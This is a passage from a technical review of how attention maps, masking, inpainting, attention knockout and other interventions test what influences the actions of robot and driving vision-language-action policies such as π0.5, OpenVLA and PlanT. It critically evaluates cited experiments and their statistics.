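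The objections weaken when attention is the only route to the action and information from different items hasn't been mixed beforehand. The language experiments support this. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one question-answering task. In Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The block-stacking policy of Duan and colleagues is close to this case, because its last attention step averages raw block positions and the action depends on little else.

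In such a policy, the plain weight can even be a better guide than the corrected contribution. Suppose object A is 1 cm to the right of the gripper with a weight of 0.9, and object B is 20 cm to the right with a weight of 0.1. The weighted average position is 2.9 cm to the right, of which A contributes 0.9 cm and B contributes 2.0 cm, so B ranks first by size of contribution. But if the weights stay the same, moving A by 1 cm shifts the average by 0.9 cm, while moving B by 1 cm shifts it by only 0.1 cm. A's contribution is small only because positions are measured from the gripper and A is close to it.

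π0.5 satisfies only half of the condition. Its action expert receives image information through attention alone, but the patches have already mixed, and the expert collects from them in many layers.

### Corrected maps

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of its value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on a German-to-English translation network, using human judgements of which words correspond. The correction reduced the error rate from 68.5% to 60.4% averaged over layers, and from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer. Choosing the right layer therefore reduced the error far more than the correction did. The test measured agreement with human labels, not influence on the output.

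Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer $l$ to get a matrix $W_l$, add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Suppose an action query gives 0.6 of its attention to a table patch in the second layer, and that patch gave 0.8 of its attention to block A in the first. After both weights are halved to account for the residual connection, this path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to A's score, even if the query never attended to A directly. Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from each input to the output.

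They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, while rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, though, so much of the problem came from treating positions in a late layer as if they were still the original words. On a sentiment classifier, rollout barely helped, with a correlation with gradients of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

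Attention rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. This implies a mixing ratio of about 49% in BERT, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8%. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's internal vectors change.

Rollout has another problem in decoders such as OpenVLA, where tokens cannot attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder that processes images and text, and instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches. On a set of labelled photographs, rollout's mean average precision was 43.6, compared with 65.5 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention and measures the effect on the output. A rollout map of OpenVLA could therefore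 highlight patches because of their position in the sequence.

Gradient-weighted attention adds information about the output. Rollout gives the same map whichever output is being explained, and it can't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) start from the chosen output and work backward. In each layer, they multiply each attention weight's relevance score by that weight's gradient, discard negative products and average over heads. They then add the identity matrix and combine the layers as rollout does. *GMAR* (2025) also uses gradients in rollout, to weight some heads more than others.

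Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over existing methods on image and text benchmarks. One benchmark tests relevance by comparing the map with the outline of the object. Another comes much closer to testing influence, by removing pixels in order of their score and checking how the classification changes. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that gradients provide most of the benefit. Removing items in order of weight times gradient often changed the classification slightly sooner than using the gradient alone, but both usually changed it much sooner than using the weight alone.

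For a robot, one would choose one part of the action as the output. Block B's position might strongly affect the hand's sideways movement but have no effect on whether the gripper closes, and gradient-weighted maps could show that difference. The maps would still describe only small changes around the current scene, so they could miss what the policy would do if someone moved B to the other side of the table.

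## Changing the image to see which regions alter the action

A direct way to measure the influence of block B is to edit B out of the camera image, rerun the policy with everything else unchanged, and compare the two actions. One can then check a heatmap against the result.

On recorded images, researchers compare the predicted actions at a single moment. In a simulator, they can also edit every frame of an attempt and compare success rates. These measures can give different results. If hiding C shifts the hand by a centimetre and the policy corrects the error at the next step, C has some influence on the action but the success rate stays the same.

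### What to put in place of an object

When object A is removed from the image, the policy responds to whatever fills the gap as well as to A's absence. Black pixels remove A's colour and texture but leave a dark shape that shows where A is. Blurring keeps A's position and rough colour. Filling the gap with an average over the training images avoids extreme values, but hardly any real patch looks like that average. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills in a plausible background, produces the image closest to a real photograph.

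Policies rarely see black rectangles in training. If covering a region with one changes the action a lot, the policy may depend on that region, or the unfamiliar rectangle itself may have caused the change.

Inpainting varies in quality too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate three object-removal methods on driving scenes. The average ratings were 3.40, 3.65 and 4.61 out of 5. The highest-rated method also edits pixels outside the object's outline, so it can remove shadows, reflections and glare. If a taillight's red glare stayed in the image after the car was removed, the network could still infer that a car was there. The team checked the edited scenes and excluded any that still contained such clues.

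To judge whether a change was large, Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of blanking all the cameras, which moved the predicted paths of their four driving models by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres. A shift of 30 cm is about a tenth of that effect.

Even perfect inpainting can produce an unfamiliar input. If the instruction is "put A on B" and A has been removed, no action is correct, and the demonstrations contain no such scene. Moving A avoids this problem, but it tests whether A's position matters rather than its presence. As a control, inpainting an empty piece of table as large as A would show how much of the change in action comes from the editing itself.

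### Attention in driving networks, 2017 to 2026

Self-driving car researchers were editing images to check attention by 2017. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to predict steering from about 16 hours of front-camera video, mostly of highways in clear weather during the day. The network had soft attention over a grid of 200 image positions.

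Kim and Canny (2017) treated the attention map as a list of regions that might affect steering. In their view, attention has to pick up anything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers determine whether it does. To find the regions that affected steering, they sampled 500 points from the map, grouped them into clusters and drew an outline around each cluster. They then set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. The map shown to the user kept only the clusters that made a difference.

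Kim and Canny concluded that some attended regions influence the steering and others are spurious. Their procedure can remove spurious regions from a heatmap, but it can't find an influential region that received little attention, because it doesn't test such regions. It also measures how much accuracy the prediction loses rather than how much the prediction changes, so it would miss a billboard's influence if blacking out the billboard happened to move the prediction closer to the human driver's steering.

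Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) tested attention differently with PlanT, a transformer that learned to imitate a rule-based expert driver in a simulator. Like the block-stacking policy, PlanT receives a list of objects, in this case vehicles and pieces of the route. It also learned to predict where the other vehicles would go next, so it wasn't trained on actions alone. At every moment of a drive, the researchers showed the expert only the vehicle to which PlanT gave the most attention. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score.

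PlanT's attention was therefore very good at finding the vehicle a driver needs to know about. But the expert was driving in this test, so the result doesn't show whether that vehicle influenced PlanT.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, point out this gap and ran the missing experiment on a successor, PlanT 2.0. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object in turn from the network's input and recorded the change in the planned speed, $\Delta v_o$, and the average shift in the planned path, $\mathrm{ADE}_o$. Deleting an entry from a list leaves no hole to fill, but it isn't free of side effects. PlanT 2.0's output changes slightly when the same objects arrive in a different order. The researchers measured this noise and counted an object as influential only if its removal had a larger effect than nearly all of it:

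$$R_o=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)>1$$

They then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, this rule flagged the influential object 98.3% of the time. On multi-lane roads and at intersections, it flagged 85% to 91% of the influential objects in scenes with one, but slightly less than half in scenes with two.

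False alarms were common. When the rule flagged a single object, that object was influential in only 27.9% of cases on straight single-lane roads and in about half of cases at intersections. These figures are also favorable to the rule, because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used a lenient threshold to measure how many influential objects it caught and a strict one to measure false alarms, and no single threshold did well on both measures.

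PlanT 2.0 tended to attend to the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle was affecting its plan. In one intersection scene, it attended to a car leaving the junction, while the car that influenced its plan was crossing in front. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the model learned this from the expert, which sets its speed according to the vehicle ahead.

The high noise threshold may explain some of the false alarms, since a car that slows PlanT 2.0 by 1.5 m/s counts as having no influence. The method of combining the weights also mattered. Attention from the last layer alone did worst on both measures. Rollout gave fewer false alarms than adding up the weights from all heads and layers, but missed more influential objects.

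### Removing objects from street photographs

With camera images, researchers again have to choose what fills the gap left by a removed object. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) chose inpainting over blurring or a plain colour so that the edited images would look real. They call their method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They removed one object at a time from 210 street scenes, producing 3,062 pairs of images. They then gave these to Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from Nvidia, and measured the average distance between its mean predicted paths before and after each removal.

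Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m on average, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Larger objects tended to have more influence, but traffic lights had more than cars despite being smaller. Where the researchers could identify the colour of the light, removing a red one had over three times the effect of removing a green one (0.76 m against 0.23 m). These averages look sensible for a driving model.

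The results for individual objects look much less sensible. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. When the team repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. That is still better than chance, which would be 20% in a scene with 15 objects.

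Panda and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the scene as a whole more than to any single object. A person on a crossing and two red lights are each a reason for the car to stop, so removing one of them may change little. But random variation could have produced some of their results. The model samples its paths, and the researchers don't report how far the average path moves when they rerun the model on an unedited image. They also find it revealing that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, but a removal with no real effect would do that about half the time by chance.

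They also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so even with realistic inpainting, the full input was one the model would not normally receive.

### Random masks and the Interventional Significance Score

One-at-a-time removal misses objects that back each other up. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use a method that hides many regions at once and works out afterwards which of them mattered. They call the result the Interventional Significance Score, and they tested it on a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on simulated tasks. For each sampled moment, the calculation goes as follows:

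1. Run the policy on the original images to get an action $a^*$.
2. Draw a random 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is either visible or hidden, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
3. Blur the hidden cells, run the policy on the result, and compute the squared distance $\delta_k$ between the new action and $a^*$.
4. Add $\delta_k$ to the score of every cell that this mask hid.
5. Repeat with 100 masks, then divide by the number of times one would expect a cell to be hidden.

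If $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 when mask $k$ leaves cell $i$ visible and 0 when it hides it, and $p$ is the probability that a cell stays visible, the score of cell $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\delta_k$$

For moments between the sampled ones, the method interpolates.

For example, suppose that block A appears in two cells, one in the overhead image and one in the wrist image, and that $\delta$ is 1 when a mask hides both and 0 otherwise. Removing one cell at a time would give both a score of zero, because hiding either alone has no effect. If random masks hide each cell half the time, each of A's cells gets a score of 0.5, because half of the masks that hide it also hide the other. A cell showing empty table gets 0.25, so A's cells rank above it.

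In the example, even the empty table scores above zero, because some of the masks that hide it also hide A. This doesn't affect the expected ranking, but it means that a score above zero is not evidence of influence, and that a map of raw scores makes the background look more important than it is. With only 100 masks, chance can also reorder cells whose scores are close.

There is some distance between the theory in the paper and the calculation. Zhang and colleagues define the score as the change in the policy's whole distribution of actions when the average vector from the training data replaces one item. The calculation blurs pixels in many cells and compares single actions. They show that the squared distance is a fair substitute if the actions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, because the divergence between the old and new distributions is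 then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\mu-\mu'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This masking test can fail when several different actions are reasonable. If the arm could pass C on either side, for example, a small edit might change which side it picks and produce a huge $\delta$. π0.5 also starts from random noise, so the masked and unmasked runs need to start from the same noise, or $\delta$ will include differences the mask didn't cause.

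The paper isn't clear about how much of the image a typical mask hides. It sets $p$ to 0.3, but one passage describes $p$ as the probability of keeping a cell and another describes it as the masking ratio. The masks therefore blur either 70% or 30% of the image, and the input would look much less natural at 70%.

Scoring one moment takes 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a normal run of the policy, so the method suits analysis after the fact. Testing all 768 patches of the three camera images separately would take several times longer.

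### The Nuisance Mass Ratio and success

Zhang and colleagues use these scores to ask whether a policy depends on parts of the image that shouldn't matter. The simulator divides each image into the robot itself, the things the task requires (task objects and supporting surfaces such as a table), and nuisance regions, which are everything else, including walls, reflections and distractor objects. If $H_k$ contains the top $k$ per cent of the image by score, and $\Omega$ is the nuisance region, the Nuisance Mass Ratio is the average over images of

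$$\mathrm{NMR}_k=\frac{|H_k\cap \Omega|}{|H_k|}$$

A ratio of 0.4 means that 40% of the most influential area was in places that have no bearing on the task.

The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task and five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24% at the new ones. Tasks with a higher Nuisance Mass Ratio had lower success rates. Of the five cut-offs they tried (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20), $k=10$ gave the strongest correlation, −0.77.

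This is one of the few results that connect influence inside the image to success across many tasks, and a correlation of that size is hard to dismiss. But it rests on less data than it seems to, because the graph's 205 points come from 41 tasks with five seeds each, and many tasks had the same success rate with every seed. Choosing the best of five cut-offs also slightly inflates the correlation, although the paper reports that it was only somewhat weaker at the extreme cut-offs.

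The correlation is across different tasks for one policy, so differences between the tasks could produce it. New tasks probably have both lower success and more influence from the background, so pooling them with familiar tasks could create much of the correlation. Tasks with small objects might also be harder and have more nuisance area where a high score could fall. A better test of whether reliance on the background causes failure would compare several policies on the same task, or reduce one policy's reliance on the background and see whether it succeeds more often.

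A low Nuisance Mass Ratio doesn't show that a policy uses the right object, either, because the ratio counts the robot's own arm as a legitimate influence. A policy that moved to a memorised spot using only the view of its arm, and not block A, would have a ratio of zero.

### Is masking better than attention?

Zhang and colleagues also compared their score with two maps that need only one run of the policy. One uses attention, and the other uses the token norm, which is the length of each patch's vector. In 1,000 episodes, they altered the nuisance regions by adding texture, warping the image, or blurring random patches. They then checked whether a map changed more when the action changed more.

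| Map | Correlation between change in map and change in action, for the three alterations |
|---|---|
| Masking score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

The masking score came first every time, and the paper takes this as evidence that it is the most faithful of the three. However, the test favours the masking score, because the score is calculated from changes in the predicted action and the test measures how well each map follows those changes. An alteration that makes the policy behave differently will tend to change any map built from its behaviour. The patch alteration also uses the same kind of random mask and blur as the score.

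The test also doesn't check whether a map highlights the right place. A meaningless pattern of stripes that shifted in step with the predicted action would get a nearly perfect correlation without locating anything. A better test would hide each map's highest-ranked regions, using a kind of replacement that none of the maps was built with, and compare how much the action changes.

The attention in this comparison comes from the last layer of π0.5's image encoder, where image patches attend to each other before the model combines them with the instruction. Heatmaps of robot policies usually show a different kind of attention. Zhang and colleagues did not test attention from the action expert to the image, which is a much more natural candidate for explaining an action.

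Squaring the correlations suggests that attention accounts for 24% to 41% of the variation in how much the action changed, compared with 41% to 61% for the masking score. Part of attention's share may come from the size of the alterations, since a larger nuisance region means more altered pixels, which would change the map and the action together. The same applies to the token norm, though, and attention did better than it on all three alterations. These results count against the view that attention is uninformative, but they come from one model, so they don't settle how the methods compare in general.

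In a separate test, the team added noise to nuisance regions in 200 episodes and measured how closely each map still matched its original. The similarity was 0.995 for the masking score, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for the token norm, where 1 means no change in pattern. Stability is a weak test of an explanation because a map that never changed would score 1.

### Hiding the target, the gripper and the robot

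Scores for single moments don't show whether a policy can still finish the task. Shi and colleagues hid parts of the image throughout each attempt on four LIBERO suites, filling them with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic. The table gives the average drop in success, in percentage points. Without masking, π0.5 succeeded in 87% of attempts and OpenVLA in 70%.

| Hidden region | π0.5: background colour | π0.5: black | π0.5: mosaic | OpenVLA: background colour | OpenVLA: black | OpenVLA: mosaic |
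|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 | 46 | 29 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| Gripper | 53 | 7 | 12 | 52 | 9 | 35 |
| Whole robot | 56 | 14 | 19 | 69 | 66 | 67 |
| Robot except gripper | 7 | 5 | 3 | 47 | 48 | 40 |
| Background | not tested | 25 | 8 | not tested | 30 | 3 |

Replacing the robot in the image with background colour lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 points, almost to zero. π0.5 started with a higher success rate, so its rate could fall further, and comparing the two models' drops can mislead.

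The results depended heavily on what filled the hidden region. Hiding the target lowered π0.5's score by 76 points with background colour but by only 29 with a mosaic. Shi and colleagues explain that a mosaic keeps some of the object's shape and position, and that a black mask can leave a visible outline. Hiding the gripper hardly affected π0.5 when the mask was black but greatly impaired it when the mask was background colour, so studies that each used only one of these fillings would have disagreed about whether the gripper matters to the same policy. π0.5 probably needs to see where the gripper is but not what it looks like.

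All three fillings were about equally harmful, so OpenVLA's dependence on the robot isn't an artefact of one of them. It also doesn't seem to be a general sensitivity to mosaics, because a mosaic over the background reduced performance by only 3 points. Shi and colleagues describe the dependence as brittle and a possible visual shortcut, but some dependence on the robot is reasonable. OpenVLA gets only one camera image and has to locate the hand in it, whereas π0.5 also has a wrist camera, which moves with the hand.

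This defence is incomplete, because OpenVLA also lost 47 points when the rest of the robot was removed but the gripper stayed visible. π0.5 lost only 7 points from the same edit. Masking alone can't show whether OpenVLA uses the arm's shape to work out the hand's position or never learned to handle images of a gripper with no arm attached.

### When hiding the target changes little

Some individual results are surprising given the average drops. Shi and colleagues also tested X-VLA, another VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of tokens. On the Object suite, X-VLA succeeded in 94% of attempts with the target painted over in background colour, compared with 99% normally. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57% with the target painted over. On LIBERO-10, with the target hidden, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in every attempt at one task but in at most 4% of attempts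 at each of the other nine.

If a robot still picks up an object that has been painted over in its camera image, it must be getting the location from some other source. It may have memorised the location, or the painted patch may be visible enough to show where the object is. Moving the object, and the patch with it, would distinguish the two explanations, because a policy that had memorised the location would reach for the old place instead of following the patch.

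The results for π0.5 are puzzling in the opposite way. On the Object suite, its success rate fell from 96% to 13% when background colour hid the target, which looks like strong evidence that it finds the target by sight. Yet in the swap experiments of *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object used to be and closed its gripper on something else. If it relies on a memorised place, it is unclear why hiding the object there should matter so much.

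The two teams may have used differently trained versions of π0.5, which could explain some of the difference between their results. But both results would also make sense if π0.5 uses memory to choose where to reach and then needs to see some object there to complete the grasp. The target's presence would then have a large effect on the action, while its identity would have little. Hiding an object therefore shows that the policy needs something in that region, but testing whether the object's identity matters requires swapping it for another object.

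### Editing out distractors while the robot runs

Most of these experiments use edits to diagnose a policy, but an edit can also improve it. In *Run-time observation interventions make vision-language-action models more visually robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2025) change what the policy sees while the robot is working. Shi and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that VLAs are sensitive to distractors and background changes.

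In the block-stacking example, this would mean painting out C and D before the image reaches the policy. If the robot then stacks A on B more reliably, C or D must have been influencing its movements. The approach needs a separate judgement about which objects are irrelevant. The policy's own attention would be a risky basis for that judgement, because if the policy attends to C by mistake, C would stay in the picture and A might be erased.

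## Blocking attention and changing the instruction

Editing the camera image shows what a policy needs to see, but not how that information gets through the network to the action. Attention knockout tests the route. It leaves the image alone and prevents chosen items from attending to others, by adding a mask $M$ to the attention scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

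$M_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ where query $i$ must not attend to item $j$, and 0 everywhere else. The knockout sets the blocked weights to exactly zero, and the softmax divides their share among the remaining items, so the weights on those items increase.

If the robot fails after an attention route is knocked out, the route was necessary under that intervention, but it may not have been sufficient. Suppose one attention head passes on block A's position and another passes on B's, and the policy needs both to stack A on B. Blocking either head makes the policy fail, but neither head is enough on its own. If the robot still succeeds after a knockout, the policy may still have used the blocked route, because another head may carry the same information.

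Activation patching tests sufficiency more directly. A researcher runs the policy on "put A on B" and stores its activations, the vectors inside the network. The researcher then runs the policy on "put C on B", but replaces its activations at one chosen place with the stored ones. If the arm now heads for A, the stored activations at that place were enough to redirect it, given everything else in the second run.

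### Two routes from the image to the action

Shi and colleagues applied knockout to π0.5 and OpenVLA, with 200 episodes for each LIBERO suite. They blocked attention either while the model was processing the image and instruction or while it was generating the action. The table gives success rates in per cent when attention was blocked in every layer.

| Model | Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
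|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text, and action to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
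| OpenVLA | Action to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Text to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 almost never succeeds when its action tokens can't attend to the image. OpenVLA still succeeds in 44% of episodes on the Spatial suite under the same block. It has no other sensor and no memory of earlier steps, so without any visual information it would output the same movement at every step. The information must have reached the action tokens through the text. OpenVLA's text tokens can attend back to the image patches, and the action tokens can then attend to the text.

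This is a serious problem for heatmaps of attention from actions to the image. Suppose the representation of the word "block" picks up A's location from A's patches in an early layer, and the action tokens attend to that word in a later layer. A's location then controls the movement, but the heatmap may show no attention on A. The overlap scores for OpenVLA earlier in this report come from such maps, so an object that received little attention may still have had a strong influence.

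In π0.5, the instruction can also influence actions indirectly, because image patches can attend to it. Blocking attention from actions to text barely affects three of the four suites, but blocking attention between the image patches and the instruction lowers success on the Goal suite from 96% to 11.5%. A map of attention from actions to words would therefore miss most of the instruction's influence.

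The 0% for OpenVLA without text shows that the model depends on its text positions. It doesn't show that the model depends on the meaning of the instruction, because the block covers the whole prompt, including fixed wording such as "What action should the robot take to", and all of those positions can hold visual information.

### What a collapse to zero can mean

Two results for π0.5 show that a knockout can be misleading. Blocking attention between image and text reduced success on LIBERO-10 to zero, but success rose to 71.5% when Shi and colleagues also blocked attention from actions to text. Attention between image and text therefore can't be essential for these tasks, since the policy mostly succeeds without it. The action expert probably did worse with text vectors computed without the image than with no text because those vectors were unlike any in training.

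The team included some knockouts as controls. Preventing actions from attending to the instruction's words lowered π0.5's score by only 1.3 points on average, and blocking a newline token lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4. So blocking attention doesn't automatically break these models. But blocking the images disturbs the attention layers far more, because two camera images have hundreds of patches and an instruction has only a handful of tokens. Blocking an equally large random set of patches would be a stricter control.

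On LIBERO-10, blocking just two tokens, the one that marks the start of the text and the newline after it, lowered π0.5's success from 93.5% to 57.5%. Blocking the instruction's words lowered it only to 86%. The two tokens have no meaning themselves, so they may be attention sinks whose removal forces weight onto other tokens. They can also attend to the image and instruction, so they may be storing useful information. Blocking them can't distinguish these explanations, but patching in their activations from a different scene could.

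Shi and colleagues also blocked attention in single layers and in windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers, because residual connections can carry information past a single blocked layer. On LIBERO-10, blocking attention to the image around one critical layer reduced π0.5's success to 4%. OpenVLA had several vulnerable groups of layers. For π0.5, a heatmap averaged over all layers could therefore hide the few layers that matter most.

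All of these knockouts removed a whole image or a whole text. They show that vision matters and which routes visual information takes, but not which objects matter. Testing block A's influence would require blocking attention to A's patches alone and comparing the result with blocking the same number of patches on C or the table. Even that could underestimate A's influence, since neighbouring patches may already encode its position.

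### Pruning patches that draw too much attention

Some researchers intervene on attention to improve a policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, propose Distracting Token Pruning, which removes image patches that seem irrelevant but receive a lot of attention. It works in three steps:

1. Average the attention from the instruction's words to each patch in a few chosen layers, smooth the map, reduce the scores near the corners, and keep the highest-scoring patches as the important region.
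2. Find the highest attention $a_m$ that the action token gives to any patch in that region.
3. Remove every patch outside the region whose attention exceeds $\tau a_m$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, and generate the action again.

One set of tests used three VLAs and four simulated tasks with a WidowX robot arm. Average success rose from 29.2% to 37.5% for SpatialVLA, from 6.2% to 11.5% for Nora and from 68.7% to 74.0% for UniVLA. The percentages imply 24 attempts per task, so these gains are eight, five and five extra successes out of 96, and any one of them could be due to chance. It's more persuasive that average success also rose by 1 to 2.5 points in the tests with a second simulated robot, and that Nora improved on all four LIBERO suites, most on LIBERO-10 (from 69.6% to 76.2%).

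In a control test, removing random patches from outside the important region lowered SpatialVLA's success on the WidowX tasks to 17.7%, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer patches. The drop also means that either the "unimportant" region contains patches the policy needs or the policy performs poorly when its input has gaps.

A second control, which removed the smoothing and the corner penalty, was less favourable to the method. SpatialVLA's success was 29.2%, the same as with no pruning, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no pruning. The models' own attention from words to patches was therefore not enough to improve success on these tasks, and the gains depended on a rule the researchers added that favours the middle of the image. Li and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold separately for each model, and if they used the test tasks to do so, the gains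 are somewhat inflated.

The gains from pruning show that the removed patches had some influence on the action, because otherwise removing them would change nothing. They don't show that the original attention weights caused the failures. Pruning a patch removes its content but also increases the weight on everything that remains, so a policy that responds too weakly to block A could improve simply because A's weight grew, whatever the pruned patches contained. To show that misplaced attention causes failures, one would also want to add attention to the same patches in successful episodes and check whether the robot starts to fail.

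As further evidence, Li and colleagues report that in all three models, failed episodes had more attention outside the important region than successful ones, especially in the middle of the episode, when the robot is grasping and moving the object. This correlation fits their account, but failure could also cause attention to spread. For example, a robot that has just knocked A over faces an unfamiliar scene, which may scatter its attention. Harder tasks could also cause both more failures and more scattered attention.

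### Retraining a few heads

In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained only the attention heads most relevant to a new task, to adapt π0 and π0.5 to it from 20 demonstrations. To score a head, they took its output at one moment of a demonstration, found the most similar outputs in the other demonstrations, and averaged the actions that went with them. A head scored well if this average was close to the demonstrator's real action. They then trained the 20 highest-scoring of the backbone's 144 heads.

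On a real robot arm, with 40 trials per task, π0.5 did better on four of five tasks than it did with LoRA, a standard method. For example, its success rate at placing a cube in a bowl rose from 65% to 80%. On the fifth task, pressing a button, its success rate fell from 90% to 85%. π0 improved on all five tasks, in one case from 45% to 75%.

The experiments suggest that the new method's success depended on more than correcting where the original models attended. When Mitra and colleagues trained only the queries of the 20 selected heads, which determine where those heads attend, the robot put a marker in a mug in 10% of trials, no better than without any training. Success reached 80% when they also trained feed-forward layers, which process information after attention has gathered it.

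The choice of heads seems to matter. Training all 144 heads in the same way gave 45%, compared with 72.5% for the best 20. Choosing 20 heads by adding noise to each head and measuring how much performance dropped gave only 15%, although the paper describes the selection methods as achieving comparable success. If the 15% is right, the heads the model most depended on were poor ones to retrain, so a head's influence on current behaviour doesn't determine its value for learning a new task.

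The robot experiments lack the most useful control, a set of 20 random heads. In a separate test, Mitra and colleagues used heads to classify which task a robot was doing. Accuracy was 86.75% with the best 20 heads, 82.5% with a random 20, and 81.25% with the worst 20. Information about the task was spread across most of the heads, so finding it in one head is weak evidence that the head is special.

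### The right object without the instruction

A policy can attend to a relevant object because the instruction names it or because the scene makes only one task likely. If every training scene with a moka pot and a stove ended with the pot on the stove, the policy could attend to the pot without using the instruction.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this by giving π0.5 an empty instruction. The last row of knockouts for π0.5 in the table above comes close to the same experiment, because it should leave the instruction no route to the action. The two teams used different methods, but their results have the same order:

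| LIBERO suite | Normal, Shi and colleagues | Instruction blocked, Shi and colleagues | Normal, Grant and colleagues | Empty instruction, Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 71.5% | 86.4% | 56.6% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 70.5% | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| Object | 99.5% | 46.0% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal | 96.0% | 10.5% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeds at about that rate or lower on Goal, but more than half the time on LIBERO-10 and Spatial, where the scene usually shows which task to do. An attention map that highlights the right object on those two suites is therefore weak evidence that the policy has understood the instruction, and the Goal suite would be a much better test.

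Shi and colleagues changed the object named in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. Three of the changes lowered success sharply. Asking for a frying pan on the stove instead of a moka pot lowered it from 75% to 30%. Asking for a mug instead of a book, or a white bottle instead of a black bowl, each lowered it from 90% to 30%. The other four changes did much less harm or none. For example, asking for milk instead of butter lowered success from 100% to 90%, and asking for a red mug instead of a white one raised it from 75% to 100% in one task.

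They conclude that text has a real but limited influence, and that the policy often continues with the original task. If the simulator was still checking for the original goal, a drop in success shows that the new word disrupted the old behaviour, but not that the robot went for the frying pan. It would be useful to know whether attention moved to the frying pan in those episodes. If attention followed the new word but the arm did not, that would be clear evidence that a policy can attend to an object without the object influencing its actions.

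### Impossible instructions

In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang and colleagues gave policies instructions that the scene made impossible, such as picking up a white bowl when the only bowls were black, or putting a bottle under a cabinet where it couldn't fit. A policy that followed the instruction should fail. But across three suites and four kinds of impossible instruction, π0.5 still succeeded at the original task 88% to 98% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT 90% to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness".

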